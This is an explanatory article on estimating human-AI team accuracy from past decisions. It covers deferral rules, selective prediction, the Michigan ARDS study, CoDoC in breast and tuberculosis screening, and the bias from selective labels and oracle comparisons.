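# Evaluating human-AI teams from past decisions

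## Human-AI teams and the records used to judge them

In a human-AI team, a person and an AI system share a set of decisions, such as which patients have a disease or which photographs from a nature reserve contain an animal. Before setting up such a team, an organisation will want to know how often the team would be wrong, compared with the person alone or the AI alone. Evaluators often estimate this from past decisions. They collect cases that people have already judged, run the AI on the same cases, and calculate how the two together would have done under some rule for dividing the work. This calculation, called a replay, combines human and AI decisions that evaluators recorded separately for each case, so the people never work with the AI. The estimate can be right only if people would have made the same decisions as members of the team.

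### A hospital with three options

Acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) is a form of lung failure that affects over 200,000 people a year in the United States and kills about 40% of them. Physicians often diagnose it late or miss it. One of the main signs is clouding of both lungs on a chest X-ray. A hospital with an AI model trained to find that sign has at least three options. Physicians can read every X-ray, the AI can read every X-ray, or the hospital can divide the X-rays between them.

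In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues (2023) compared these options on 414 chest X-rays from 115 patients at the University of Michigan. Nine physicians had rated X-rays from the set on a scale from 1 (certainly not ARDS) to 8 (certainly ARDS), and the researchers put the AI's output on the same scale. Physicians alone were right 80.8% of the time on average, and the AI alone 84.7%. The best way of dividing the work let the AI decide unless its score fell between 3.5 and 5.5, the uncertain middle of the scale, in which case a physician decided. This approach was right 86.9% of the time, with physicians reading only about a fifth of the images. It did better than the AI alone because physicians were right on 69.8% of the X-rays where the AI was uncertain, compared with 59.6% for the AI.

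The margins of error are roughly four percentage points either side, so the gap between 84.7% and 86.9% is not large. The more basic problem is that no physician in the study took over a case from the AI. The physicians had rated the X-rays on their own, and the researchers substituted those ratings for the AI's wherever the AI was uncertain. Farzaneh and colleagues describe the analysis as retrospective and hypothetical. A hospital that chose the third option because of the 86.9% figure would be adopting an arrangement that nobody had yet observed.

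### Deferral, abstention and the rules behind them

Deferral means passing a decision from the AI to a person. A deferral rule determines which cases go to the person (the deferred cases) and which the AI decides (the kept cases). An AI abstains when it withholds its output on all or part of a case, so that the person decides without it.

An AI defers when it leaves the decision to a person, and abstains when it hides its prediction from that person. The two usually go together, but either can happen alone. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked people whether photographs from motion-triggered wildlife cameras contained an animal. Some photographs came with a message that the AI had deferred but predicted no animal, which is deferral without abstention. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues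 (2025), the AI abstained without deferring. Clinicians made every diagnosis themselves, and the AI could show its predictions for pneumonia and heart failure while hiding the one for chronic lung disease in the same patient. In place of a hidden prediction, the clinicians read "the model defers to you", so the abstention was announced rather than silent.

Selective prediction models answer some cases and decline others. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, count papers by C. K. Chow from 1957 and 1970 among the earliest work on them. They describe such a model by its coverage, the share of cases it answers, and its risk, its average error on those cases. This definition does not include a human teammate. A designer can usually lower the risk by accepting lower coverage. In the simplest version, every refusal carries the same penalty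 c, and the model should answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident, so with a penalty of 0.1 it answers when it is at least 90% sure.

Learning to defer takes the person's accuracy into account. The term comes from *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), which proposed training a model to either predict or pass the case to a person, with the aim of maximizing the accuracy of the whole system. The paper's example is a melanoma detector that does badly on a non-pigmented form of the disease. A selective predictor would decline those cases, but if the doctor who receives them does even worse, the system makes fewer mistakes when the model answers despite its low confidence. The paper also showed that selective prediction is a special case of learning to defer in which the person is equally accurate on every case.

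Mozannar and Sontag (2020) showed in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, when all errors count equally, the best possible rule is to defer a case to a person when that person's chance of being right on similar cases is at least as high as the probability the model assigns to its best answer. Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to its reading of an X-ray. Under this rule, the model's reading is used if physicians get such X-rays right 65% of the time, but the X-ray goes to a physician if they get them right 80% of the time. A rule that defers whenever the model's probability is below 90% would send the X-ray to a physician in both cases.

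To learn such a rule, a developer needs to know how well people do on different kinds of cases. Mozannar and Sontag assume a data set in which each entry contains the case, its true label and a sample of the expert's decision. Madras and colleagues treat the person as a "fixed, unknown black-box", and *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) likewise treats the expert as "a fixed predictor". "Fixed" here means that the physician's answer may depend on the X-ray but not on how the X-ray reached the physician. This simplifying assumption makes algorithms easier to design, and replays also rely on it.

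### Scoring the decisions

Physicians' accuracy of 80.8% was measured against a reference standard, the label that evaluators treat as the truth when they score decisions. In the Michigan study, at least six physicians reviewed each X-ray along with other information about the patient, and the majority vote became the label. When the researchers scored an individual physician, they left out that physician's vote so that physicians weren't graded partly against their own answers. The majority can still be wrong, and at least two physicians disagreed with it on a quarter of the X-rays. Bondi and colleagues used a consensus of volunteers as the label, so the consensus scores 100% by construction, while individual volunteers scored 96.1%.

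Given a reference standard, the usual measures for a yes-or-no decision are these:

- A false positive is a "yes" on a case without the condition, and a false negative is a "no" on a case with it.
- Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that get a "yes". False negatives lower it.
- Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that get a "no". False positives lower it.
- Accuracy is the share of all cases that get the right answer.

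Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how common the condition is. If p is the share of cases with the condition, accuracy = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity. In the Michigan set, 88 of 414 X-rays had ARDS, so p is about 0.21. The AI's sensitivity of 0.789 and specificity of 0.864 then give an accuracy of about 0.85, close to the reported figure.

Accuracy alone is a poor guide. A rule that answered "no ARDS" to every X-ray would be right 78.7% of the time, only two points below the physicians' accuracy, but it would miss every patient with the disease. The physicians caught about 73% of the X-rays with ARDS. Two arrangements with the same accuracy can therefore differ a good deal in which patients they misdiagnose, and a hospital may care much more about a missed case of ARDS than about a false alarm.

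### Three human decisions for every case

Each case has a true label, y, which the reference standard supplies as well as it can, and an AI decision, a. Getting a is easy, because a fixed model normally returns the same output for the same X-ray whether or not anybody looks at it. The human decision is harder to pin down, since a person may respond to the circumstances as well as to the X-ray. There are three to keep apart:

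- h(none) is the decision the person makes with no AI involved, in other words the solo decision.
- h(abstain) is the decision the person makes when the AI is in use but withholds its output on this case.
- h(shown) is the decision the person makes when the AI's output is visible.

Different arrangements produce different decisions from this list. If the AI decides the kept cases and withholds its output on the deferred ones, the team's decisions are a on the kept cases and h(abstain) on the deferred ones. If a decision aid always displays its prediction, every decision is h(shown). The clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues saw some predictions and not others, so their decisions were a mixture of h(shown) and h(abstain). None of these arrangements produces h(none).

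It is easy to run h(none) and h(abstain) together, because in both the person has no prediction to look at. Jabbour and colleagues draw the line between them: in one setting the AI does not exist, and in the other the person knows that it has hidden something. They name the Michigan ARDS study among those that treat the two as equal, which is the unchanged-behaviour assumption. (The two papers have an author in common, Michael Sjoding, so this is partly a research group questioning its own earlier method.)

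Statisticians call quantities like the three h's potential outcomes. They are the results the same case would produce under different conditions, and only one of them occurs. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to deferral in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* and trace it to work by Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and Donald Rubin in 1974. Their potential outcomes are whether the AI would get a case right and whether the human would, so they have one human decision where the list above has three. Nobody can observe the same unit under two conditions at once, which the statistician Paul Holland called the "fundamental problem of causal inference." A physician who reads an X-ray without the AI reveals h(none) for that X-ray on that occasion. The same physician could read it again a month later with the AI, but that is a second occasion, and the physician may remember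 the image or have changed their mind for unrelated reasons.

The average effect of showing a recommendation is easier to estimate than its effect in a single case. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, write a judge's bail decision as D(1) with an algorithm's recommendation and D(0) without it, which correspond to h(shown) and h(none). In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen set of cases. The judge's decisions agreed with the algorithm in about 70% of the 943 cases without the recommendation and about 75.5% of the 948 cases with it, a difference of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). The recommendation therefore probably changed some decisions, but no single case can show this because we observe only D(1) or D(0) for each.

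The cases without a recommendation in this trial are arguably not pure examples of h(none) either, because the same judge received recommendations on other cases. This is closer to having an AI that sometimes gives no recommendation than to having no AI at all. But the trial withheld recommendations at random, so a missing recommendation did not indicate that the case was difficult for the algorithm.

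### Why evaluators work from solo decisions

The records behind most replays contain h(none) but not the other two. The Michigan physicians rated their X-rays without the AI. Volunteers labelled the wildlife photographs for a public project on animals in the Serengeti. Bondi and colleagues point out that Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar also evaluated an earlier deferral system using labels from people who did not know they were part of a human-AI team.

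Such records are still a good starting point because they are cheap and quick to use. The Serengeti labels are free to download, and once human decisions exist, adding an AI to the comparison takes only the time needed to run it. Madras and colleagues note that a developer does not need decisions from the particular person who will receive the deferred cases, and could sample many people instead. Palomba and colleagues observe that randomised trials are the standard way to measure a policy's effect but can be too costly or unethical.

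A replay also puts no patient at risk. The division of labour that did well in Michigan would have the AI read 79% of X-rays for ARDS without a physician, and no one would check its answers. Farzaneh and colleagues expect that it would have to meet stringent Food and Drug Administration requirements before any hospital in the United States could adopt it. It makes sense to check on archived images whether such a strategy looks promising before asking for permission to try it on patients.

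Developers probably care most about being able to test any number of rules on one set of records. Farzaneh and colleagues compared five ways of combining physicians and AI on the same X-rays. For one of them, a weighted average of the two ratings, they tried 21 different weights for each physician. Because every rule is tested on the same patients, a difference between two rules cannot be due to one getting easier cases. In a live trial, where people use the system in their real work, each variant would need its own patients.

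The search can be much wider than that. Bondi and colleagues used a deferral rule with two thresholds, and the AI defers when its score falls between them. They chose the thresholds by trying every pair on a grid. If the grid moved in steps of one hundredth, they would have tried 5,151 rules, all of which they could score with existing human labels. From the results they picked a rule that deferred 1% of the photographs, and only then did they recruit people to judge photographs that the AI had deferred.

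## How a replay estimates team performance

The evaluator starts a replay with solo decisions and reference labels for a set of past cases, then follows five steps.

1. Run the AI on the cases and record its answer and its confidence on each.
2. Choose a deferral rule, such as deferring every X-ray that the AI scores between 3.5 and 5.5.
3. Use the rule to sort the cases into kept and deferred ones.
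4. Take the AI's answer on each kept case and the solo decision on each deferred case. This list stands in for the team's decisions.
5. Score the list against the reference standard, as one would for a single decision-maker.

### The formula

Accuracy on the whole set is a weighted average of accuracy on its two parts. If d is the deferred share, then

team accuracy = (1 − d) × AI accuracy on kept cases + d × human accuracy on deferred cases.

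The accuracy of the AI alone splits in the same way:

AI accuracy = (1 − d) × AI accuracy on kept cases + d × AI accuracy on deferred cases.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the gain from adding people:

gain over the AI alone = d × (human accuracy − AI accuracy, both on deferred cases).

The team and the AI give identical answers on the kept cases, so those cases don't affect the difference in their accuracy. A rule therefore beats the AI alone only if people do better than the AI on the deferred cases, regardless of who is better overall. Similarly, the gain over the person alone is (1 − d) × (AI accuracy − human accuracy), with both accuracies measured on the kept cases.

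In the Michigan study of ARDS, where d was 0.208, the gain is 0.208 × (0.698 − 0.596), or about 0.021. Adding this to the AI's 0.847 gives 0.868, which matches the reported 0.869 apart from rounding. On 414 X-rays, the gain is about nine extra correct answers.

The team's accuracy depends heavily on which cases the rule defers. If the hospital had deferred a random 20.8% of the X-rays, physicians would have read them with their usual accuracy of 80.8%, and the team would have scored about 83.9%, slightly worse than the AI alone.

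The replay fills in the human term with solo decisions, so it assumes that people decide the same way when a case is deferred to them. If physicians did ten points worse on deferred X-rays than they had on their own, the whole gain would disappear. Palomba and colleagues treat the gain from deferral as a causal effect, but leave the influence of deferral on human behaviour to future work.

### Four strategies and an audit in Michigan

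Farzaneh and colleagues used the same ratings to compare four strategies and an auditing scheme modelled on a commercial product, Oxipit ChestEye.

- In the "AI-aided physician" strategy, the physician reads every X-ray, and the AI's answer replaces the physician's if the physician was uncertain (a rating of 4 or 5 on the eight-point scale).
- The "physician-aided AI" strategy is the reverse, and is the deferral rule described above.
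- A third strategy averages the two ratings and diagnoses ARDS if the result is at least 4.5.
- A fourth does the same with unequal weights. For eight of the nine physicians the best weights were 0.3 for the physician and 0.7 for the AI, so a physician's 2 and an AI's 6 combine to 4.8, which counts as ARDS.
- In the audit, the physician and the AI both read every X-ray, and if they disagree, the answer of a second, randomly chosen physician stands.

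| Strategy | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Physician readings per 100 X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 80.8% | 72.7% | 83.8% | 100 |
| AI alone | 84.7% | 78.9% | 86.4% | 0 |
| AI-aided physician | 82.4% | 73.5% | 85.6% | 100 |
| Physician-aided AI | 86.9% | 79.6% | 89.3% | 21 |
| Average | 86.0% | 77.4% | 89.0% | 100 |
| Weighted average | 87.1% | 79.5% | 89.7% | 100 |
| Audit | 87.1% | not given | not given | 123 |

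The top three are effectively tied, so the reason to prefer physician-aided AI is its lower workload. It needs about a fifth as many readings as the weighted average and a sixth as many as the audit.

Adding physicians in this way raises specificity by 2.9 points over the AI alone, but sensitivity by only 0.7. A hospital that mainly wanted to miss fewer cases of ARDS would gain very little from it.

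The AI-aided physician strategy does badly because physicians said they were uncertain on only 5.6% of X-rays. On those X-rays, the AI was right 79.4% of the time and the physicians 62.6%. The AI was more accurate when it was more confident, but this was less true of the physicians, apparently because a few were confident without good reason. Farzaneh and colleagues add that physicians might have rated their certainty differently if they had known they could hand a case to the AI.

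The reference standard was the majority vote of the nine physicians (a radiologist, five senior intensive-care physicians and three trainees). The average rating broke ties. The researchers left out each physician's vote in turn, which produced nine slightly different reference standards. They scored the AI and every combined strategy against all nine and averaged the results.

### CoDoC: learning the rule from the records

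The Michigan rule defers cases in the middle of the AI's scale, regardless of how accurate physicians are on them. CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), a learning-to-defer system from Google, uses past records of both people and AI to choose which scores to defer. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described it in a 2022 preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, and *Nature Medicine* published a revised version in 2023.

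CoDoC needs three values for each past case: the AI's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's yes or no, and the true label. It doesn't need the images or access to the diagnostic AI's internals, so a hospital could add CoDoC to a product it isn't allowed to modify.

It works by estimating, for each possible score, whether the clinician or the AI does better on cases with that score. Suppose the AI says "yes" at some score. Deferring changes the answer only when the clinician says "no". That helps if the patient is healthy and hurts if the patient is sick. If λ is the weight placed on sensitivity and 1 − λ the weight on specificity, the advantage of deferring at that score is

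(1 − λ) × (share of healthy patients who have this score and get a "no" from the clinician) − λ × (share of sick patients who have this score and get a "no" from the clinician).

Where the AI says "no", the calculation instead weighs the sensitivity gained from the clinician's "yes" answers on sick patients against the specificity lost from "yes" answers on healthy ones. CoDoC defers wherever the advantage is positive. Suppose that, over some range of scores where the AI says "yes", the clinician would clear 3% of all healthy patients and 1% of all sick ones. Deferring then raises specificity by three points and lowers sensitivity by one. This is an advantage with equal weights, but not with λ at 0.8, because 0.2 × 3 is less than 0.8 × 1.

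Few patients in a screening programme have the disease, so at any one score the records may contain one cancer or none. Searching for the thresholds that perform best on the records, as Leibig and colleagues had done with German breast screening data, can therefore leave many thresholds tied. CoDoC smooths the shares across neighbouring scores before it compares them. This made almost no difference on large data sets, but it helped on a set from New York University with only 26 cancers to learn from.

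#### Breast screening

The British test used mammograms from 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In Britain two readers judge each mammogram, and a third may arbitrate. CoDoC could pass a case to the first reader or to this whole process. For each option, the researchers tuned one version of CoDoC for sensitivity and another for specificity.

| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
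|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC and first reader, tuned for sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC and first reader, tuned for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC and double reading, tuned for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC and double reading, tuned for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

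The most impressive arrangement, in the last row, would detect as many cancers as double reading while reducing callbacks from 48 to 41 per thousand women and readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7. DeepMind's announcement, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023), reports a 25% reduction in false positives, somewhat more than the roughly 20% that the preprint's specificities imply.

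The versions tuned for sensitivity look less clearly like an improvement. Dvijotham and colleagues count a result as no worse if it is within five percentage points, which is a lot of specificity to lose in screening. Even a drop from 96.1% to 95.1% means about ten more false alarms for every thousand healthy women.

In the New York data, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, with about half the readings. But the test half seems to have included only about 30 cancers, judging by the figures given for the data set. A sensitivity of 96.7% would then be 29 out of 30, and one more miss would lower it by more than three points.

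#### Tuberculosis

The tuberculosis data came from 23,954 people screened in Dhaka, Bangladesh. The task was to decide from a chest X-ray who should have a laboratory test, and the test result served as the label. Dvijotham and colleagues tried CoDoC with five commercial AI products, using half of the people to fit the rule and the other half to score it. For three of the products, CoDoC raised specificity by 2.7, 1.7 and 5.0 points without a meaningful loss of sensitivity, but required one radiologist reading for every three or four people. For the two most accurate products, it did not improve on the AI alone.

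To find out why, the researchers let the system defer up to ten separate ranges of scores and fitted it directly to the test cases. This would inflate an estimate of performance, but even then the system could barely improve on those two products. Radiologists were not better than the AI in any range of scores large enough to matter.

Dvijotham and colleagues assume that clinicians and the AI read cases independently, and say that measuring the effect of interaction between them would require prospective studies. They also note that the New York set had more cancers than is usual in American practice, and that the comparison leaves out diseases other than tuberculosis that a radiologist may notice on a chest X-ray. Dvijotham and Cemgil call the research "purely theoretical".

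In British double reading, the second reader can see the first reader's opinion, so the recorded outcome already reflects the readers' influence on one another. A replay that defers to double reading also assumes that this influence would stay the same.

### Choosing the rule and scoring it on the same cases

The CoDoC researchers set their test cases aside until the rule was final. An evaluator who doesn't do this will tend to overstate the human-AI team's accuracy, because the rule with the best score probably got it partly by luck. If someone tries 20 equally good rules, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best score will on average be nearly two points too high. In a replay, rules tested on the same cases share much of their random error, so the overstatement is usually smaller, but it doesn't disappear.

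*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from fact-checking. An AI system and several hundred online workers separately judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. The AI judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed with the most common one. The rule sent a sentence to people if the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, which was true of 280 sentences. On those, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, a difference of 10.8 points. The formula gives a gain of 280/1,918 × 10.8, or about 1.6 points, which matches the reported rise in accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

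But Jain and colleagues picked 62% because it was among the most accurate thresholds on those same 1,918 sentences. The reported p-value of 0.012 for the improvement over the AI doesn't account for their search over thresholds. A range of other thresholds also beat the AI, so the gain is probably real but a little smaller than reported.

The Michigan study mostly avoids this problem because the researchers took its uncertain band from the meaning of the rating scale instead of searching for the best one. The weighted average is more vulnerable. They chose each physician's weight using the other eight physicians, and this tests the weight on a new reader but on the same X-rays.

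The most thorough recent test is *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, in which Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected human and AI answers to 3,957 questions on topics such as factual errors, deceptive behaviour and unsafe plans by AI systems. They fitted their rules on one part of the data and scored them on the rest, trying 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Half of the pairings used people who had worked without AI help, as in an ordinary replay. For each combination, they reported whichever rule did best on the test questions, which makes the rules look more accurate than they are. Even so, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the human and AI answers alone. Some combinations did improve accuracy, so publishing only those would have made the method look successful.

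### Whose accuracy, and on how many patients

The human accuracy of 71.3% in the fact-checking study comes from a majority vote. Each sentence had about 5.5 ratings on average, and pooling them raised human accuracy on the full set from 75.1% to 80.6%. The replay therefore estimates the performance of a team that sends each uncertain sentence to five or six people. An organisation using one person per sentence should expect a smaller gain. If single raters are also 5.5 points less accurate than the vote on the deferred sentences, the gain falls from 1.6 points to about 0.8. Shi and colleagues also use pooled ratings, taking the most common answer of three raters.

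Farzaneh and colleagues scored physicians one at a time and then averaged the results, which is closer to how a hospital would work. The average still hides differences between physicians. The physician-aided AI strategy was more accurate with a physician's readings than that physician was alone in eight of nine cases, but the improvement was statistically significant in only three. The formula is also only approximate when applied to averages. For the AI-aided physician strategy, it predicts an accuracy of 81.7% from the average figures, whereas the reported accuracy is 82.4%. This is probably because physicians differed in how often they were uncertain, and those who were uncertain more often had more to gain.

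A rule fitted to one group of readers may also work poorly for another. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on British readers whose decisions it had not learned from, and found that sensitivity, specificity or both improved for every reader.

A replay can also understate its margin of error by treating related cases as independent. The 414 Michigan X-rays came from 115 patients, and the 88 showing ARDS came from only 30. Two X-rays of the same lungs a day apart look much alike, so an AI that misreads one will probably misread the other. Treating all 414 as independent would give a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either side of the AI's accuracy. Farzaneh and colleagues resampled whole patients instead of individual X-rays, and their margin is about four points.

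Margins on overall accuracy are a poor guide to the gain, however, because the team and the AI agree on every kept case. The gain depends only on the deferred X-rays, of which there were about 86. On those, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy is 62.3% to 76.7% for physicians and 49.8% to 69.5% for the AI. The intervals overlap, so it is uncertain whether the best strategy in Michigan beats the AI alone.

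### Labels that come from the readers

Suppose two readers judge every mammogram, and a third opinion settles the label only when they disagree. When they agree, their shared judgment becomes the label, so both are counted as right even if they are wrong. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) reanalyses about 200,000 mammograms labelled this way. In a replay, such labels inflate the human term in the formula but not the AI's term, so deferring to the human looks better than it is.

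Leaving the physician under test out of the majority label, as in Michigan, removes their direct effect on it, but the label can still contain mistakes that physicians share. If most of them misread the same faint shadow, the label will be wrong. A physician who makes the same mistake will then be scored as correct, and an AI that reads the X-ray correctly will be scored as wrong.

This is a particular problem for a replay because the deferred cases tend to be the difficult ones, where experts disagree and the label is least reliable. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* also sorted chest X-rays by how far experts agreed on the label. People and AI models scored above 0.80 only where agreement was at least 80%. Physicians' ten-point advantage on the deferred X-rays in Michigan may therefore be measured against some of the least reliable labels in the set.

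Biopsies and laboratory tests avoid the problem because their results don't depend on who read the image. But patients nobody suspected of having the disease may never have been tested.

### The score of a team that always picks the right answer

Papers on human-AI teams often report how accurate a team would be if it always used whichever answer was right. The name for this imaginary rule is an oracle. It fails only when the person and the AI are both wrong, so

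oracle accuracy = AI accuracy + share of cases where the AI is wrong and the person is right.

In the data of Shi and colleagues, the AI (Anthropic's Sonnet) was right on 65.3% of questions and groups of three people on 62.5%. People were right and the AI wrong on 12.7%, so an oracle that always chose the right answer when either had it would score 78.0%. On average, the rules they tested captured almost none of this possible gain over the AI alone.

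An oracle that picks the right answer whenever either the person or the AI has it overstates what a real team could achieve. Choosing this way requires knowing who is right, and anyone who knew that would already have the answer. The oracle's score also includes lucky guesses. If an AI that is right on 65% of yes-or-no questions is paired with a coin, the coin will be right on half of the AI's mistakes, so the oracle scores 82.5%, although no real rule could use the coin to improve on the AI's accuracy. For the same reason, finding that people and an AI make different mistakes doesn't establish that a team could do better, since careless people also make different mistakes from the AI.

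The limit that Dvijotham and colleagues calculated for tuberculosis is more informative. It is the best performance possible for a rule that uses only the AI's score, which is the information a real rule would have. The limit is still too high because they fitted the rule to the test cases, but that makes a negative result, like those for the two most accurate products, good evidence.

### Whether the AI's uncertainty picks the right cases

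Most deferral rules rely on the AI being less accurate where it is less confident. This relationship held in Michigan and in the fact-checking study, where human accuracy also fell with the AI's confidence, but more slowly. This relationship is much less reliable elsewhere.

A common measure of how well an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones is how often it is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence would score 50%. In tests by Shi and colleagues, the models' stated confidence scored 73% for Sonnet and 68% for Gemini. With scores like these, sending low-confidence cases to people leaves many of the AI's errors in place and gives people many cases the AI had right, which they may then get wrong.

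In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) compared seven ways of choosing cases to defer on about 101,000 eye photographs, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. If a method defers the right images, accuracy on the remaining ones should rise as it defers more. Accuracy did rise for three methods based on the model's uncertainty. It fell steadily for a fourth, which runs the same network ten times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. The two methods that learned from training data when to defer worked at first but got worse, one after deferring about 15% of the images and the other after about 40%. One of these two had learned mainly to defer images with glaucoma, whether or not the model was getting them wrong.

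With some methods, a small change in the threshold could also make the share of deferred images jump, in some cases to 100%. A replay on past images would give a precise workload for a given threshold, but the workload in actual use could be quite different if new images received even slightly different scores.

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) found a similar failure with intensive-care patients in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification*. Their models used health records, chest X-rays or both to predict 25 conditions. The main model that combined the two ranked a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it 73.9% of the time. When the model could set aside its uncertain cases, this figure fell to 70.5%, averaged over different thresholds.

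They blame poor calibration, meaning that the model's stated probabilities don't match how often it is right. The average mismatch was only about 2 points across all patients, but it was 49 among patients who had the condition. Part of this gap comes from the measure itself. If 8% of patients have a condition and a model gives everyone a probability of 8%, it is perfectly calibrated overall but 92 points off for those who are ill. A deferral rule based on such a model's confidence would still be dangerous, because the model is confidently wrong about every patient with the condition and the rule would send none of them to a doctor.

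These two studies include no human decisions. They can show that a method leaves the AI with the wrong cases, but the gain from deferral also depends on how well people do with the cases they receive.

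## Outcomes and decisions missing from the record

A replay needs a true label for every case it scores and a human decision for every case that the rule defers. Past records often lack one or the other, and the gaps are rarely random, so the estimate can be wrong even if people decide deferred cases exactly as they would on their own.

### Labels that exist only where someone acted

A bank learns whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it grants the loan. A court learns whether a defendant would miss trial only if a judge releases the defendant, and a hospital may learn whether a shadow on an X-ray was cancer only if a physician ordered more tests. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017).

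D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem of missing outcomes as a graduate student, when he advised a company that wanted to use machine learning for very small loans. If the model would have rejected a loan that the loan officers had granted, it was easy to evaluate, because the repayment data showed whether the borrower defaulted. If the model would have approved an applicant the officers had turned down, there was no loan and so no repayment data. Similarly, medical records can show whether an AI was right to clear a patient whom physicians tested, but not whether it was right to flag a patient whom nobody tested.

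Suppose physicians have read 1,000 chest X-rays for signs of lung cancer. They sent 100 of the patients for tests, which found 60 cancers, and sent the other 900 home. An evaluator now replays a rule under which the AI decides 800 cases and defers 200. The team and the physicians can differ only on the kept cases, where they disagree about 50 patients:

- Physicians tested 20 patients whom the AI would have sent home. The tests found cancer in 4 of them, so the AI would have been right about 16 and wrong about 4.
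- The AI flags 30 patients whom physicians sent home. Nobody knows how many of them had cancer.

Among the 20 tested patients, the team made 12 more correct decisions than the physicians. If none of the 30 untested patients had cancer, the AI's flags for them were all false alarms, and the team is 18 correct decisions behind overall, a loss of 1.8 percentage points. If all 30 had cancer, the team is 42 ahead, a gain of 4.2 points. The team would find between 56 and 86 cancers, compared with the physicians' 60. The team and the physicians would make the same number of correct decisions if 9 of the 30 had cancer.

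Hundreds of other patients also have no test result, but the team and the physicians make the same decision about them, so these patients don't affect the comparison. The evaluator can therefore put limits on the difference between the team and the physicians without knowing how accurate either is. In this example, D'Amour's formula for the width of the range is (1 + ℓ) × the share of patients whom the AI flags and nobody tested. Here ℓ is how many times worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm, so the range widens as missed cancers matter more. With ℓ = 1, the width is 2 × 30/1,000, or 6 points, which matches the distance from −1.8 to 4.2.

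#### Narrowing the range

To get a single number, the evaluator has to assume something about the 30 patients. If the evaluator leaves out everyone without a test result, physicians were right about 60 of the 100 tested patients and the team would be right about 72, a 12-point advantage. This comparison omits all 30 of the AI's unchecked flags and any cancers the physicians missed. If the evaluator instead assumes untested patients are healthy, the result is the worst case of −1.8 points, and every cancer the physicians overlooked counts as a correct decision. This assumption also hides more of the missed cancers in some groups of patients if physicians test those groups less often.

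A more plausible assumption is that the 30 resemble tested patients with similar AI scores. If 60% of those tested patients had cancer, then so did 18 of the 30, and the team gains 1.8 points. But physicians may have sent the 30 home for a reason missing from the records, such as an older X-ray with the same harmless scar. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes a related problem in training, where a model that learns only from tested patients estimates how likely cancer is in someone a physician thought worth testing, not in anyone with that X-ray.

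*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions for justifying a single estimate. Among cases with the same recorded features, whether a label is missing must be unrelated to what the label would have been, and every kind of case must have some chance of being labeled. If the decision-maker saw something that isn't in the records, the paper derives only a range.

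An evaluator can also make an assumption between these extremes. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) does this by limiting how far cases without outcomes may differ, on average, from cases with them. In the example, the evaluator might assume that the untested patients had cancer between half as often and just as often as tested patients with similar scores. Between 9 and 18 of the 30 would then have had cancer, and the gain would be between 0 and 1.8 points. If the lower limit were a third as often, the range would start at −0.6. Readers can then judge whether the assumption that makes the team look better is believable.

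Evaluators can also use differences between decision-makers, as in a method Lakkaraju and colleagues propose called contraction. Suppose one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and another releases 80. The evaluator removes the 10 defendants the algorithm rates riskiest from the lenient judge's 90, then counts how many of the remaining 80 missed their trial. If fewer did so than among the strict judge's 80, the algorithm is better than the strict judge at choosing whom to detain. This works even if the judges relied on impressions nobody wrote down, as long as both see similar defendants. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, also used differences between judges, and they list "constructing unbiased decision counterfactuals" as one requirement for getting value from such predictions. Contraction can't evaluate an algorithm that would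 release people whom even the lenient judge detained. In the hospital example, it would help only if some physicians routinely tested the kind of patient that others sent home.

A range of estimates for the difference between two error rates can still show which is higher if the whole range is above or below zero. In the Dane County bail trial, the algorithm never made decisions alone, and nobody could observe how defendants who had to post cash bail would have behaved without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues still showed that the algorithm alone would have made significantly more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes. It would have required cash bail from too many people who would have caused no trouble.

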